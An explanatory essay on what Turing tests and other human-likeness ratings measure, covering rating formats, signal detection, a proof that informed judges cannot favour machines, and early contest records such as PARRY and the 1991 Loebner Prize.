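# When machines are rated more human than people: what human-likeness evaluations measure

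## What a human-likeness rating is and why people should set its ceiling

A human-likeness rating is any verdict, choice, rank or score by which a judge records how human something seems. Researchers collect these ratings for chatbots, synthetic voices, computer-made faces and simulated characters. The judge is usually a person, although some studies use a language model. Many tests also include human foils, real people whose words, voices or faces the same judges rate as a benchmark for the machines.

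The human foils sometimes score lower than the machines, although one would expect them to win or at least tie. *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, from UC San Diego, describes an experiment in which judges exchanged text messages with a person and a language model at the same time and then decided which was the person. When OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was given a persona prompt, an instruction telling a model what sort of person to play, judges picked it in 73% of trials and the real person in 27%. A result in which machines do better than the foils is an above-human score. Ben Bergen, one of the researchers, concluded that the Turing test is increasingly "measuring humanlikeness". This is hard to reconcile with how badly the humans did, although it is a natural reading of the test.

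### Turing's imitation game

The design goes back to the British mathematician Alan Turing (1950), who in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* replaced the question "Can machines think?", which he considered too meaningless to discuss, with a game. A judge (Turing's "interrogator") questions a man and a woman by teleprinter, without seeing them, and tries to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the judge, while the woman tries to help. A machine then takes the man's part, and Turing asked whether the judge would be wrong as often as before.

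The first benchmark was therefore how often the judge erred when a man pretended to be a woman. A machine that caused more errors than the man would have been the better impostor. Later in the paper, Turing restated the game with a man in the woman's part. In the usual modern version, a machine and a person both present themselves as human, and the judge decides which is the person. The person in this version isn't imitating anything, so it is much less clear what a machine has achieved by being picked more often.

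Turing also mentioned a two-party form without the second player, which he likened to an oral examination. In a broadcast discussion, *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?* (1952), he replaced the lone judge with a jury that would sometimes face a machine and sometimes a real man. The machine had to fool a "considerable proportion" of the jury. Neither version contains the 70% figure that people often attach to the test. That figure comes from Turing's forecast that in about fifty years an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes. *Who are you?* (2026) correctly distinguishes this forecast from the criterion. If a machine only just met the forecast, the judge would still tell it from the human in seven games out of ten.

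Turing assumed that a machine's best strategy was to give the answers a man would naturally give, though he expected it to make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic. He considered whether a strategy other than imitating a person might work better, but thought any such effect was unlikely to be great. A machine that only gave natural answers should match people's scores but not exceed them, so above-human scores are a reason to ask again whether another strategy works better.

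### Four rating formats and their parity points

Later studies have mostly used four formats. Parity, the point at which machines and foils are level, falls in a different place in each.

| Format | What the judge does | Where parity lies |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | Meets one party or item at a time and answers "human" or "machine" | Judges call machines human as often as they call the foils human |
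| Forced choice | Meets a machine and a foil together and picks the human | The machine's win rate, its share of the picks, is 50% |
| Ranking | Puts several parties in order from least to most human-like | Machines and foils have equal average ranks |
| Numerical scale | Gives each item a score, for example for realism | Machines and foils have equal average scores |

The verdict format causes the most confusion, because a score of 50% looks like parity with people and usually isn't. In one two-party test, which *Who are you?* cites, judges called the best version of GPT-4 human in 49.7% of games and real people human in 66%. A later controlled test, which *Identity from the Outside* (2026) summarises, gave 54% for GPT-4, 67% for people and 22% for ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. *Judging the Judges* (Rathi, Bergen and Jones, 2025) describes judges as being at chance with GPT-4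 and takes this to imply that current language models pass the two-party test. That seems too generous, because judges called people human more often than they did GPT-4, so they must have noticed some difference.

The calculation changes again when judges can give a third answer. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), a Finnish Turing test, also let judges say they were undecided. It scored them with a ratio on which zero means chance, and the published ratios match the number of correct identifications minus the number of incorrect ones, divided by the total. In 36 games, the final assessments were 17 correct, 16 incorrect and 3 undecided, which gives a ratio of 0.03. This is very close to chance, but with so few games the true value could be somewhat higher or lower.

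*Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (Shieber, 1994) reproduces the scoring form from the first Loebner Prize contest, held in Boston in 1991. Each judge ranked the computer terminals from least to most human-like, then drew a line through the list to separate the supposed computers from the supposed people. The average rank decided the prize. The organisers also wanted the line because a rank shows only how a program compares with the other entrants, and the best of a poor set of programs can outrank the rest without convincing any judge that it is a person.

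The wording of a numerical scale matters because rating a face as realistic may not be the same as judging it to be human. In reviewing research on faces, *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* distinguishes studies in which judges more often labelled computer-made faces "human" from work in which they rated such faces as more realistic. A judge might find a studio portrait less realistic than a snapshot while being sure that both show real people.

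### Constructs and validity

Psychologists who design examinations and personality tests have long had to ask whether a score means what its users think it means. They call the quality a test is supposed to measure its construct. For the ratings discussed here, the construct is usually resemblance to real people. Validity is the degree to which evidence and theory support a particular interpretation and use of a score. Samuel Messick's *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) argues that validity is a property of the interpretation, not of the test itself, and applies this to judgements and ratings as well as examination marks. So the same 73% might be good evidence that a program can fool strangers in a short chat, but poor evidence that it behaves as people do.

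Messick argued that a test score is one indicator of a construct among many and doesn't define it. Defining human-likeness as whatever the Turing test measures would conflict with this. GPT-4.5 would then be more human-like than the people it was compared with, and there would be nothing left to explain. But the result would be much less useful, because it would give no grounds for expecting the program to resemble people outside the test.

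Messick named two threats to validity. Construct underrepresentation occurs when a test leaves out important parts of the construct. A driving test held only in a car park, for example, can check steering and parking but not how a candidate handles junctions, fast traffic or pedestrians. Construct-irrelevant variance occurs when something other than the construct affects scores. If the examiner gives directions in a language the candidate barely speaks, the candidate may fail for reasons unrelated to driving. Irrelevant factors can also raise scores. A candidate who has practised for weeks in the same car park will look like a better driver than they are. Messick called this construct-irrelevant easiness, and it is the form that matters most when a machine scores higher than expected.

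Messick held that both threats operate in every assessment. Five minutes of small talk leaves out most of what people do, and a program might also gain points in that time through some trick of style. People can disagree, however, about what counts as irrelevant. Messick's example was skill in communicating mathematical ideas, which could be treated as a contaminant in a test of mathematical knowledge but is part of the broader construct of "mathematical power". Spelling mistakes in a chat pose a similar problem. If a program makes them about as often as people do, they are part of its resemblance to people, but if it makes far more and judges reward the surplus, the extra points don't reflect resemblance.

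### Measuring separation with d′

Percentages from the verdict format mix up two things: how well judges can tell people from machines, and how ready they are to answer "human". Signal detection theory, which psychologists first applied in studies of perception, separates them. The theory treats each judge as having an impression of humanness that varies from item to item, and as answering "human" whenever the impression exceeds some threshold. A lenient judge sets the threshold low and calls nearly everything human. The measure d′ ("d-prime") is the distance between the average impression that people make and the average impression that machines make, in units of standard deviation. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the standard formula, which for separate verdicts on people and machines becomes:

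d′ = z(share of humans called human) − z(share of machines called human)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so that z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. A d′ of zero means that judges cannot separate the two classes, and larger positive values mean better separation.

In *AI Hyperrealism*, Miller, Steward and colleagues (2023) showed 124 adults photographs of White faces, one at a time, and asked whether each was a real human or computer-generated. Participants called 51.1% of the real faces human and 65.9% of the generated ones. Since z(51.1%) is about 0.03 and z(65.9%) is about 0.41, d′ is roughly −0.38. The paper gives −0.49 because its researchers calculated d′ for each participant and then averaged, which produces a different result when z is nonlinear.

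d′ is useful for comparing judges who differ in leniency. Rathi and colleagues had people read transcripts of earlier Turing tests, and these readers called one version of GPT-4o human 84% of the time, against 73% for real people. Both figures are well above those for the faces because the readers were more willing to answer "human". Yet d′, which is z(73%) minus z(84%), is also about −0.38.

A forced choice needs a different formula, because the judge compares two impressions directly and can be right more often for the same underlying separation:

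d′ = √2 × z(accuracy)

Accuracy here is the share of trials in which the judge correctly picks the human. When a machine wins 73% of trials, accuracy is 27%, z is about −0.61, and d′ is about −0.87. It helps to check which format a study actually used. Miller and colleagues describe their task as a two-alternative forced choice, but each participant saw a single face and chose between two answers, which makes it a verdict. Treating 65.9% as a win rate would give a d′ of −0.58, which is considerably exaggerated.

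Stanislaw and Todorov attribute negative values of d′ to sampling error or to "response confusion", such as answering yes when one meant no. Neither explanation fits the face data well. The average was too far below zero to be a plausible accident of sampling, and Miller and colleagues found the same reversal when they reanalysed another team's data on White faces. It is also unlikely that so many people kept choosing the wrong answer by mistake. Miller and colleagues concluded that participants did discriminate between the two kinds of face, "but in the wrong direction". The exact size of d′ is less certain than its sign, because the formula assumes that impressions of people and of machines follow normal curves with equal spread, and single verdicts are not enough to test that assumption.

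### What could lift a machine above people

If a rating measured whether something is human, human foils would always get the highest possible score, because they are human by definition, and a machine could at best equal them. A rating that puts machines higher therefore cannot be measuring whether something is human.

A machine that scores above human is still distinguishable from people. Judges who could find no difference would pick it as the human half the time. If they pick it 73% of the time, there is a difference, and anyone who reversed their answers would find the real person in 73% of trials. A judge who knew exactly how people and machines behave, and used that knowledge well, would provably not favour the machine on average. The gap must therefore come from something about the judges' expectations or about what they are really rating. There are four main candidates.

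The machine may fit a stereotype. Judges expect people to talk or look a certain way, and a program can match those expectations more closely than a particular person does, especially if its instructions describe the stereotype. In that case, its score should differ between groups of judges with different expectations.

Judges may instead be rewarding quality, giving a clear voice or an engaging reply a high mark because it is pleasant, whatever question they were asked. If so, polished human foils should also outscore ordinary ones.

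A third possibility is that judges are mostly looking for signs of a machine. They expect a chatbot to be formal and correct, and they answer "human" when it isn't. The advantage this gives a machine should shrink as judges learn what newer systems are like, and *Identity from the Outside* notes that experienced judges and those familiar with language models do detect them better. A judge's explanation may not show which process was at work. In Rathi and colleagues' experiment, one participant was completely confident that GPT-4o was a person because it had written "hbu" and "prob". That slang fits a stereotype of a young person texting, but it also differs from what people expect a chatbot to write.

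Finally, the machine may really resemble people. Most users of these scores would like this to be true, and it can explain why a machine is rated as human as people are. It can explain a higher rating only if resembling people means being close to the average. Miller and colleagues suspected something similar with faces: a generator that favours the most common features in its training pictures may produce faces closer to the average than most real ones. A group of these faces would still look unlike a group of real ones, because real faces vary more.

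## How a machine can outscore the people it imitates: the theory

Bayes' rule and a little algebra prove that a judge who knew how people and machines behave would not favour the machine. The proof and the worked examples after it do not come from a published study, and the examples use invented numbers.

### The well-informed judge

Let x stand for any piece of behaviour that a judge might see, from a single word to a whole transcript. People produce x with probability p(x) and the machine produces it with probability q(x). If the judge is equally likely to meet a person or the machine, the probability that x came from a person is:

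r(x) = p(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

A well-informed judge knows p and q and gives each behaviour the score r. A behaviour that people produce three times as often as the machine scores 0.75, and one that only people produce scores 1.

The average score for people weights r by p, and the average for the machine weights it by q. The difference between the two averages is therefore:

Σ (p − q) × p / (p + q)

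Consider the same sum with q in place of the second p. The two sums add up to Σ (p − q), which is zero because each set of probabilities adds up to one. Each sum is therefore the negative of the other, and subtracting one from the other gives twice the difference we want. The subtraction also turns the top of the fraction into (p − q)², so:

average for people − average for machine = ½ Σ (p − q)² / (p + q)

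A square is never negative, so people score at least as high as the machine. The two tie only if the machine produces every behaviour exactly as often as people do.

In a forced choice, the judge sees two pieces of behaviour, a and b, and knows that one came from a person and the other from the machine. The chance that the person produced a and the machine b is p(a)q(b), and the chance of the reverse is p(b)q(a). A well-informed judge picks the more likely option by choosing the piece with the higher r as the person's. This choice is right at least half the time for every possible pair, so the machine can win at most 50% of trials against such a judge.

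A machine that imitated people perfectly would score the same as them on average with any judge, however poor, because the judge would have no difference in behaviour to respond to. If a machine outscores people by more than luck can explain, it must therefore behave differently from the people it was compared with. The judges must also be wrong about how people behave, how machines behave, or both, unless they are ignoring what they know and rewarding something else, such as charm.

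The difference in behaviour must be at least as large as the gap. In the experiment by Miller and colleagues, the gap was 14.8 percentage points so, sampling error aside, some combination of features must be at least that much more common among the computer-made faces than among the real ones.

*The Turing Test Is Not A Trick* (Harnad, 1992) defended indistinguishability from people as a scientific criterion. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) is the full account of the experiment in which GPT-4.5 won 73% of trials. It also treats indistinguishability as the logic of the test, and it concludes that GPT-4.5 passes. Judges did usually mistake GPT-4.5 for the real person, but Meta's LLaMa-3.1 came closer to being indistinguishable when student judges picked it as the human in 45% of trials, which did not differ significantly from chance.

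### Rewarding typical behaviour

Suppose people choose A 60% of the time, B 30% and C 10%, while a machine always chooses A. A judge might reward typicality and score each choice by how often humans make it. People then average 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.46, and the machine gets 0.60. If the judge has to pick between the machine and a person, the two tie in the 60% of cases where the person also chooses A, and the judge guesses. The machine wins half of those ties and all of the other 40%, so it wins 70% overall.

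The well-informed judge knows that the machine always chooses A, so A is evidence of the machine. A gets 0.6/1.6 = 0.375, while B and C get 1. People average 0.625, the machine averages 0.375, and it wins only 30% of forced choices. Both judges know exactly how people behave, and the only difference is that the well-informed judge also knows how the machine behaves.

Rewarding typicality is sensible against some machines. If a machine produced every behaviour equally often, q would be the same for every x and the well-informed judge would also rank behaviours by p alone. Early chat programs were a little like such a machine. Shieber shows from transcripts that the winner of the 1991 Loebner contest repeated judges' sentences back to them with the pronouns wrongly swapped, and anyone who favoured ordinary, sensible replies would have marked it down. Rewarding typicality works badly against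 a language model, which learns from human text which words are likely to come next.

One might expect a longer test to expose the machine that always chooses A. It does so only if the judge is looking for the right thing:

| Choices seen from each party | Machine's win rate, judge rewards typicality | Machine's win rate, well-informed judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 30% |
| 5 | 96% | 4% |
| 20 | More than 99.99% | Less than 0.01% |

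Twenty A's in a row is the most probable single sequence, so it gets the highest possible typicality score, but a person would produce it only about 4 times in 100,000. Any particular sequence of twelve A's, six B's and two C's is about 2,300 times less probable than that. But there are about 3.5 million ways to order this mixture, so people produce a sequence with this mixture about 5.6% of the time. Almost everyone makes at least one unusual choice, so a candidate who makes none is very unlikely to be a person.

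Variation is therefore part of resembling people, but a typicality score does not measure it. This is a serious case of construct underrepresentation, because the machine's lack of variation raises its score.

The table assumes that each person varies from one choice to the next. If instead 60% of people always chose A, 30% always chose B and 10% always chose C, twenty A's from one candidate would be unremarkable, and a longer conversation wouldn't help. The difference would appear only across candidates, because twenty copies of the machine would all choose A, whereas twenty people almost never would. Anyone who wants a model to stand in for a group of people should therefore compare many simulated people with many real ones, since a judge who meets simulated people one at a time has little chance of noticing that they are all alike.

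If judges give each behaviour a fixed score, a machine gets the highest average score by producing the top-scoring behaviour every time. This creates pressure towards uniformity even if judges don't reward typicality in particular. Developers who choose among systems by human-likeness rating are therefore selecting for uniformity, whether they mean to or not. Jones and Bergen chose their persona prompt because it did best in an exploratory study of five prompts and seven models. That is a reason to check whether the winning combination varied less than people do, though it doesn't prove that it did.

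Jones and Bergen argue that a machine cannot win a forced choice through superficial tricks alone, because it must seem more human than each real person it is compared with. The machine that always chooses A is a counterexample, since it wins 70% of the time with a single trick. Direct comparison with a person is a demanding test only if the judge compares the right things. Face-space theory applies a similar idea to faces, locating each one by its distance from an average face. Records of human behaviour can be used to look for the effect in what people and models do.

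### Judging by an outdated idea of machines

A judge may instead know people well and be wrong about machines. Suppose that 60% of people in a chat test write formally and 40% casually. Older machines wrote formally 95% of the time, but the machine in the test has instructions to sound relaxed and writes formally only 20% of the time. A judge who still has the older machines in mind will put the probability that a writer is human at 0.6/(0.6 + 0.95), or 0.39, for formal writing and 0.4/(0.4 + 0.05), or 0.89, for casual writing. This judge's ratings would average 0.41 for the older machines, 0.59 for people and 0.79 for the new machine, which would win 70% of forced choices against people.

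That is the same win rate as before, even though this machine usually behaves differently from most people. A judge who rewarded typicality would prefer formal writing here, so the machine would win only 30% of the time. The win rate alone is therefore not enough to tell whether judges are rewarding typical behaviour or avoiding what they take to be machine behaviour. That also requires data on how often people and the machine behave in each way.

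The judge underrates people who fit the old idea of how machines write. Everyone who writes formally scores 0.39, slightly less than the older machines' average. Because most people write formally, a judge with no idea of how machines write would do better than this one, so a little experience of machines can be worse than none if it is out of date. When the judge learns how the new machine writes, the score for formal writing rises to 0.75, the score for casual writing falls to 0.33, and the machine's win rate drops to 30%.

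The best evidence that real judges do this comes from ELIZA, an early and hardly human-like chatbot that Jones and Bergen included to check that judges were paying attention. Judges picked it over a real person in 23% of trials, about as often as they picked GPT-4o without a persona prompt (21%). Many who chose ELIZA said it was sarcastic or rude, which they didn't expect from an AI system. It seems to have benefited from being unlike a modern chatbot. But the effect was limited, since ELIZA still lost more than three-quarters of its trials.

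Hayes and Ford (1995), in *Turing Test Considered Harmful*, described how ideas of what is distinctively human keep changing. Complex mental arithmetic counted as evidence of intellectual talent until machines could do it. Once people knew ELIZA, Loebner judges identified other programs as machines at the first hint of a resemblance to it, and some took a woman for a machine because she wrote long, well-constructed paragraphs. Hayes and Ford expected judges to become better at detecting machines as AI progressed, much as doctors learn to recognise subtle symptoms. This holds only if judges keep up with the machines. Doctors eventually find out whether a diagnosis was right, but Jones and Bergen's participants got no feedback until they had finished all their conversations.

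### What the proof assumes

The proof assumes that the judge is equally likely to meet a person or a machine. A forced choice guarantees this because there is always one of each, and Jones and Bergen count it as an advantage of the format. Judging one party at a time does not guarantee it. Suppose that nine out of ten parties are people and that the machine still always chooses A. The probability that an A came from a person is then 0.84, so a well-informed judge will answer "human" every time. People and the machine are both judged human 100% of the time, although they behave quite differently.

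Unequal numbers therefore make a tie harder to interpret, and the formula with ½ no longer holds. A well-informed judge who applies the same starting odds to everyone will still give people an average score at least as high as the machine's (0.91 against 0.84 here). This ordering can fail if the odds differ between the two groups. For example, people could score lower simply because they appeared in a session where judges expected mostly machines, while the machines appeared in one where judges expected mostly people.

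Turing worried about a related problem in the jury version of his test. He thought jurors might call every player a machine to avoid the embarrassment of being fooled, according to Proudfoot (2024) in *The Turing Test*. That would lower the scores of both people and machines, so it could hide a difference between them but couldn't put the machine ahead. Instructions can also make one verdict depend on another. In the first Loebner contest, according to Shieber, organisers told judges that at least two of the parties were people, and equipment failures then reduced the number of people to exactly two. To follow the instructions, a judge who mistook a person for a computer also had to mistake a computer for a person.

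The other assumption is that the foils come from the population the judge has in mind. Suppose that, in the earlier example with choices A, B and C, the machine chooses A 90% of the time and B 10%. A judge who knows these figures and those for people in general will give A 0.40 and B 0.75, so the machine averages about 0.44. If the foils happen to be people who always choose A, they average 0.40 and lose. The judge is wrong only about the foils. A similar mistake may explain why some Loebner judges took a Shakespeare expert for a computer. In Jones and Bergen's experiment, GPT-4.5 won 69% of trials when students judged fellow students, against 76% among online participants. The researchers suggest that shared slang and local knowledge may have helped the students, though any such help was small.

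### Objections from fallible judges

Philosophers objected long ago that human judges' mistakes affect the results of any test that relies on them. They mostly asked whether passing the test proves intelligence, so their arguments need some adjustment to apply to human-likeness.

Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, argued that judges may reject an intelligent machine because of its "machinish" style or accept a mindless one because it is cleverly built. He pointed to the success of Weizenbaum's program (ELIZA) and asked whether a machine's ability to think could depend on how gullible its interrogators are. Gullibility alone would not put a machine ahead of people, because a judge who believes everything will call both human equally often. A judge who guesses will also produce a tie, by splitting forced choices evenly. For a machine to outscore people, judges have to be wrong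 in a consistent direction. Prejudice against a machinish style can cause this when some of the people have that style too.

An obvious remedy is to use better judges. In *The Mind as the Software of the Brain*, Block considered requiring the judge to be good at thinking, and replied that this would ruin the test as a definition of intelligence in non-mental terms. Requiring a judge of human-likeness to know how people and machines behave is not circular in this way, but it raises a practical problem. To certify that a judge knows p and q, researchers would need good data on both, and they could use those data to compare people and machines directly.

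Hayes and Ford objected on statistical grounds that a machine passes when judges fail to find a difference, which may only mean that nobody looked hard enough. An above-human score escapes this objection because it is a positive finding, and Jones and Bergen rightly regard a win rate above 50% as statistically more robust than a tie. But the finding is that the machine and the people differ, so stronger statistics weaken the case that they are alike. Hayes and Ford also argued that half the human population would fail the test, since the judge must call one of the two players a machine. This is wrong, because against a perfect imitation every person would lose about half of their games, which doesn't mean that half of all people would fail.

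Jones and Bergen cite the philosopher Keith Gunderson among those who thought the test too easy because judges are fallible. The account by Saygin, Cicekli and Akman (2000), in *Turing Test*, suggests that he had a different objection. Gunderson imagined a game in which a judge puts a foot through a hole in a wall and tries to tell a man from a woman by how each steps on it. A box that drops a rock on the foot might do as well as the man, but that would not show that rocks can imitate, because "part of what things do is how they do it". The judge is not at fault, because the foot conveys too little information. p and q could be equal for everything the judge feels while the man and the box differ in every other respect. John Stevenson replied that conversation is different, since a machine that plays Turing's game well must be able to do a great many things. His reply is fair for Turing's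 unrestricted game but much weaker for five minutes of small talk.

French (1990), in *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test*, made the opposite complaint, that the test is too hard. His interrogator first asks a sample of people from the same culture to rate, from 0 to 10, items such as "Flugly" as a name for a child's teddy bear. She then puts the same questions to both candidates and picks the one whose answers are closer to the sample's average as the human. French thought that this interrogator could always detect a computer without human experience, because people form their associations with such words over a lifetime in the world.

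French's interrogator rewards typical answers, so her method works only against a machine that cannot estimate people's average ratings. Suppose people's ratings typically differ from the average by two points and a machine's ratings always stay within one. If each person's deviations are independent, the machine would almost always be closer to the average over fifty questions. A better-informed interrogator would also compare the spread of the answers and suspect a candidate who never gave an odd one.

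Peter Turney (2001) tried to estimate answers to subcognitive questions by machine, from how often words occur together on web pages. *Why co-occurrence information alone is not sufficient to answer subcognitive questions* found that his program failed even on simple questions, and argued that a clever interrogator could identify it as a machine even if it answered many of them. This defence depends on the interrogator's skill. So does the claim in *Peeking behind the screen* (French, 2000) that no computer without human experience could pass a "rigorously administered" test, because a rigorous interrogator who expects a person to give average answers can still choose the machine.

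Defenders of the test usually answer that it provides evidence rather than proof. Saygin and colleagues describe the philosopher James Moor's version, in which a pass supports an inference that later findings can overturn. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* adds that the evidence is weak after one short game with inexperienced participants and much stronger when a machine does far better than chance in many long games against skilled ones. This reasoning works for intelligence, because with more games it becomes less likely that a stupid machine was lucky, but it fails for resemblance, because repetition doesn't remove a shared bias. The machine that always chooses A, for example, does better the longer a biased judge watches it.

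In *Rethinking Turing's Test and the Philosophical Implications*, Proudfoot (2020) defends the test in another way. She agrees that fooling a judge doesn't show that a machine's behaviour is equivalent to a person's, and argues that Turing never meant it to. In 1948 he wrote that whether we regard something as intelligent depends as much on "our own state of mind and training" as on the thing itself. Proudfoot therefore reads intelligence as a response-dependent concept, like colour, so that a computer is intelligent if it appears so to an average interrogator in an unrestricted game. On that reading, the test is about the judges' responses, so their habits are not a source of error.

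Whether or not the idea works for intelligence, it suits one meaning of "human-like" very well. If "human-like" means seeming human to ordinary people, a machine can be more human-like than a person, just as a wax apple can look more like an apple than a blotchy one from a garden. A researcher studying online impersonation may need only this meaning. But if "human-like" means resembling real people, judges can be wrong about it, because how people behave doesn't depend on anyone's impression.

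## Contest records: people judged to be machines

Many of the early cases in which judges took people for machines come from public contests. These cases establish that the mistake happens and can suggest a cause, but they can't show how common it is or confirm the explanation, because the contests had few judges, unusual rules, and human contestants with little reason to try hard. The contests did leave transcripts and sometimes a judge's own reason for a verdict.

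### PARRY and the silent typewriter

The earliest case comes from an experiment with PARRY, a program that the psychiatrist Kenneth Colby and his group at Stanford built in the early 1970s to play a paranoid patient in typed interviews. They gave psychiatrists transcripts of interviews with PARRY and with real paranoid patients, and asked them to pick out the simulation. Shieber calls this perhaps the first controlled experiment modelled on Turing's test, and reports that the psychiatrists did no better than chance, taking the real patient for the program about half the time.

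Colby's draft chapter *Validation* (1973) describes how the group obtained its interviews. Eight psychiatrists each interviewed a patient and PARRY by teletype, one after the other, and rated every reply for paranoia from 0 to 9. They learned only afterwards that one "patient" might have been a program. An assistant corrected the psychiatrists' typing errors in messages to PARRY but not in messages to the patients. Only three patients took part, one of them six times, so most of the human benchmark came from one person.

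The psychiatrists' comments suggest that PARRY did well because they could interpret its irrelevant replies, which would have exposed most programs, as symptoms. When it answered a question about the underworld with a non sequitur about gangsters, one psychiatrist thought the patient might have become too defensive to answer directly.

Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote ELIZA, mocked this in 1974. He announced a model of infantile autism that "responds exactly as does an autistic patient", meaning "not at all", and noted that it would run on a plain typewriter with no computer attached. His picture of autism was a caricature, but his objection is a good one. If researchers choose to imitate someone whose behaviour gives a judge little evidence, almost any machine can pass. The interview cannot distinguish the typewriter from the silent patient because it leaves out nearly everything about the patient,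 an extreme case of construct underrepresentation.

*Ten Criticisms of PARRY* (Colby, 1975) answers a related charge, that PARRY seemed paranoid only because its stock remarks were paranoid. Colby's group had tested a version that chose its remarks at random. On a scale of thought disorder from 0 to 9, psychiatrists gave the random version an average of 5.94, PARRY 3.78 and the patients 2.99. So the psychiatrists didn't accept just any nonsense as paranoia, and PARRY's rules for choosing a reply made a difference. This is a fair answer to the charge about stock remarks, but a weaker one to the typewriter, which the paper does not mention and which has no remarks to choose from.

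In the same paper, raters scored how well each party understood language, and an improved version of PARRY averaged 5.48, compared with 7.42 for the patients. Raters with a specific question could therefore see a difference, even though psychiatrists couldn't say which party was the machine. Colby had little faith in asking judges to identify the machine, because over a teletype, he wrote, "almost anything is accepted as being human".

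*Taking the Fifth Amendment in Turing's Imitation Game*, by Warwick and Shah, presents transcripts from practical Turing tests in which a hidden party said nothing. In every one, the judge failed to make the right identification. Warwick told Live Science, in *Flaw detected in Turing test*, that some chatbots had broken down and that no judge had been able to call a silent one a machine. He said that even a rock could pass under the rules. This depends more on the scoring than on the silence, because the organisers let judges answer "unsure" and counted that as a failure to spot the machine. If they had counted only verdicts of "human", leaving a judge undecided would not have helped a silent machine pass.

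### The 1991 Loebner contest

Colby also entered a program in the first Loebner Prize contest, which the psychologist Robert Epstein organised with money from Hugh Loebner, a manufacturer of theatre equipment. On 8 November 1991, ten judges at Boston's Computer Museum held typed conversations with six programs and two people, called foils. The organisers had recruited the judges and foils through a newspaper advertisement that asked for little beyond typing ability, and chose people with no special knowledge of computing. They had wanted four foils, but three rented computers failed to connect. They started almost two hours late with two foils and cut each conversation from about fifteen minutes to about seven.

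Nobody expected a program to pass as human under free questioning, so the committee added two rules. Judges had to keep to a single topic for each human or program, and they had to talk as they would to another person, without "trickery or guile". Joseph Weintraub exploited both rules by giving his program the topic "whimsical conversation". When the program failed to make sense, it could pass for whimsical, just as PARRY's failures had passed for paranoia. Shieber calls this trick "PARRY's finesse". After the contest, he asked Weintraub how he would have identified his own program as a machine. Weintraub suggested typing gibberish, which the rules did not allow, to see whether the program repeated it word for word.

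Weintraub won the prize, but the average rankings put both people above all six programs. Each judge also drew a line between supposed computers and supposed people. Five of the ten judges placed Weintraub's program among the people, two placed Colby's there, and one placed a simulated seven-year-old there, which makes 8 mistakes in 60 verdicts on programs, or 13%. One newspaper ran the headline "Computer fools half of human panel", which is true of Weintraub's program but suggests that it had matched the two people, whom the judges called human in 17 or 18 of 20 verdicts.

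The exact number is uncertain because of Cynthia Clay, the foil who talked about Shakespeare. Seibel bought the transcripts from the museum and interviewed her for *Turing Test, Etc* (1992). Clay was a writer who had answered the advertisement, and the interviewers made her a foil because she knew so much about Shakespeare. During the contest she warned judges that it was bad luck to name *Macbeth* and analysed the "s" sounds in Lady Macbeth's speeches. Nearly everyone asked for her favourite play, and she amused herself by giving a different answer each time. At least one judge decided she was a computer because no human "would have that amount of knowledge about Shakespeare".

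The sources disagree about how many judges made this mistake. Shieber, who was a referee in the foils' room, says three. Seibel says two, and so does Epstein, in a letter that Shieber quotes without noting the conflict. They also disagree about who was judged most human. Shieber reports that Lisette Gozo, who talked about women's clothing, was named the most human party, although one judge ranked two programs above her. Seibel says it was Clay. If Seibel is right, the person judges found most human overall was also mistaken for a computer by two of them.

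The instruction to name at least two humans is a further complication, because only two humans were left. Suppose a judge ranked Gozo first, Weintraub's program second and Clay third. The judge had to call the program human, even if only Gozo seemed convincing. A low opinion of Clay would then cause two errors, calling Clay a machine and calling the program human. Shieber thought this might explain one or two of the cases in which judges called a program human.

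Epstein replied that two judges had ignored the instruction and named only one human. His reply doesn't help much, because there were two people in the contest, so each of those judges must have called a real person a computer. If his count is right, they were the only judges who did so, and either of them who ranked Clay second would have called her human if they had followed the instruction. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the error was about Shakespeare and how much was about where to draw the line between humans and computers.

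Even the judge's stated reason can be read in two ways. Few people know as much about Shakespeare as Clay did, so the judge may have been rewarding typical human behaviour. But someone in 1991 might also have expected a computer to store many facts, so the judge may have been relying on an idea of what machines are like. That idea would have been a poor guide to the programs in the contest, which mostly turned sentences around and dodged questions.

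The judges had little chance to learn beforehand how well computers could converse. At their interviews, applicants talked to ELIZA on a laptop with no wires attached, and more than half said it was human. Rose-Ann San Martino, a judge whom Seibel interviewed, met Clay first and couldn't decide whether she was human, because she didn't yet know how well a computer could converse. San Martino found the job easier after several programs, and named repetition and unanswered questions as the best clues. The order of the conversations may therefore have affected the verdicts and put Clay at a disadvantage with at least one judge.

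### The confederate effect

Later contests produced more cases. The Dartmouth's *College hosts computer IQ contest* (2000) reported that three of the four human foils at the 2000 Loebner contest were each mistaken for a computer by at least one judge. If ten judges are each right about a foil 90% of the time, the foil has a 65% chance of being misjudged at least once. Two or three such foils out of four would therefore be normal for a fairly accurate panel.

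In *The Confederate Effect in Human-Machine Textual Interaction*, Shah and Henry named the phenomenon the confederate effect, after the contests' word for a human foil. They contrasted it with the ELIZA effect, people's tendency to credit a program with more intelligence than it has. They studied the 2003 contest, in which nine judges spent five minutes with each of two foils and eight programs and scored them on a scale starting at 1 ("definitely a machine"). The foils averaged 3.87 and 3.67, higher than every program but below 4 ("probably a human").

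One judge gave the male foil a 1 and Jabberwock, the winning program, a 4. To test whether others would agree with such verdicts, Shah and Henry showed 46 children and 53 adults one transcript each. Only 4 of 25 readers agreed with this judge about the foil, and 21 of the 24 who read Jabberwock's conversation recognised it as a machine, so the judge's reversal seems to have been personal. Readers agreed with the judges much more often about the other two conversations: 19 of 31 thought the male foil was a machine, and 10 of 19 thought the female foil was. Something in the words must have misled these readers too, unless they were already inclined to suspect machines.

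There are signs that the readers were inclined to suspect machines. Shah and Henry began each session by discussing the film *I, Robot*, and 19 of the 25 readers of one transcript decided that the human contest judge in it was a machine. Shah and Henry had also picked these four conversations because the original verdicts were badly wrong, so the percentages are not estimates of how often people are taken for machines. It is probably a smaller problem that the readers couldn't ask questions themselves. Jones, who later ran the GPT-4.5 experiment with Bergen, found that people who read transcripts judge about as well as people who hold the conversations.

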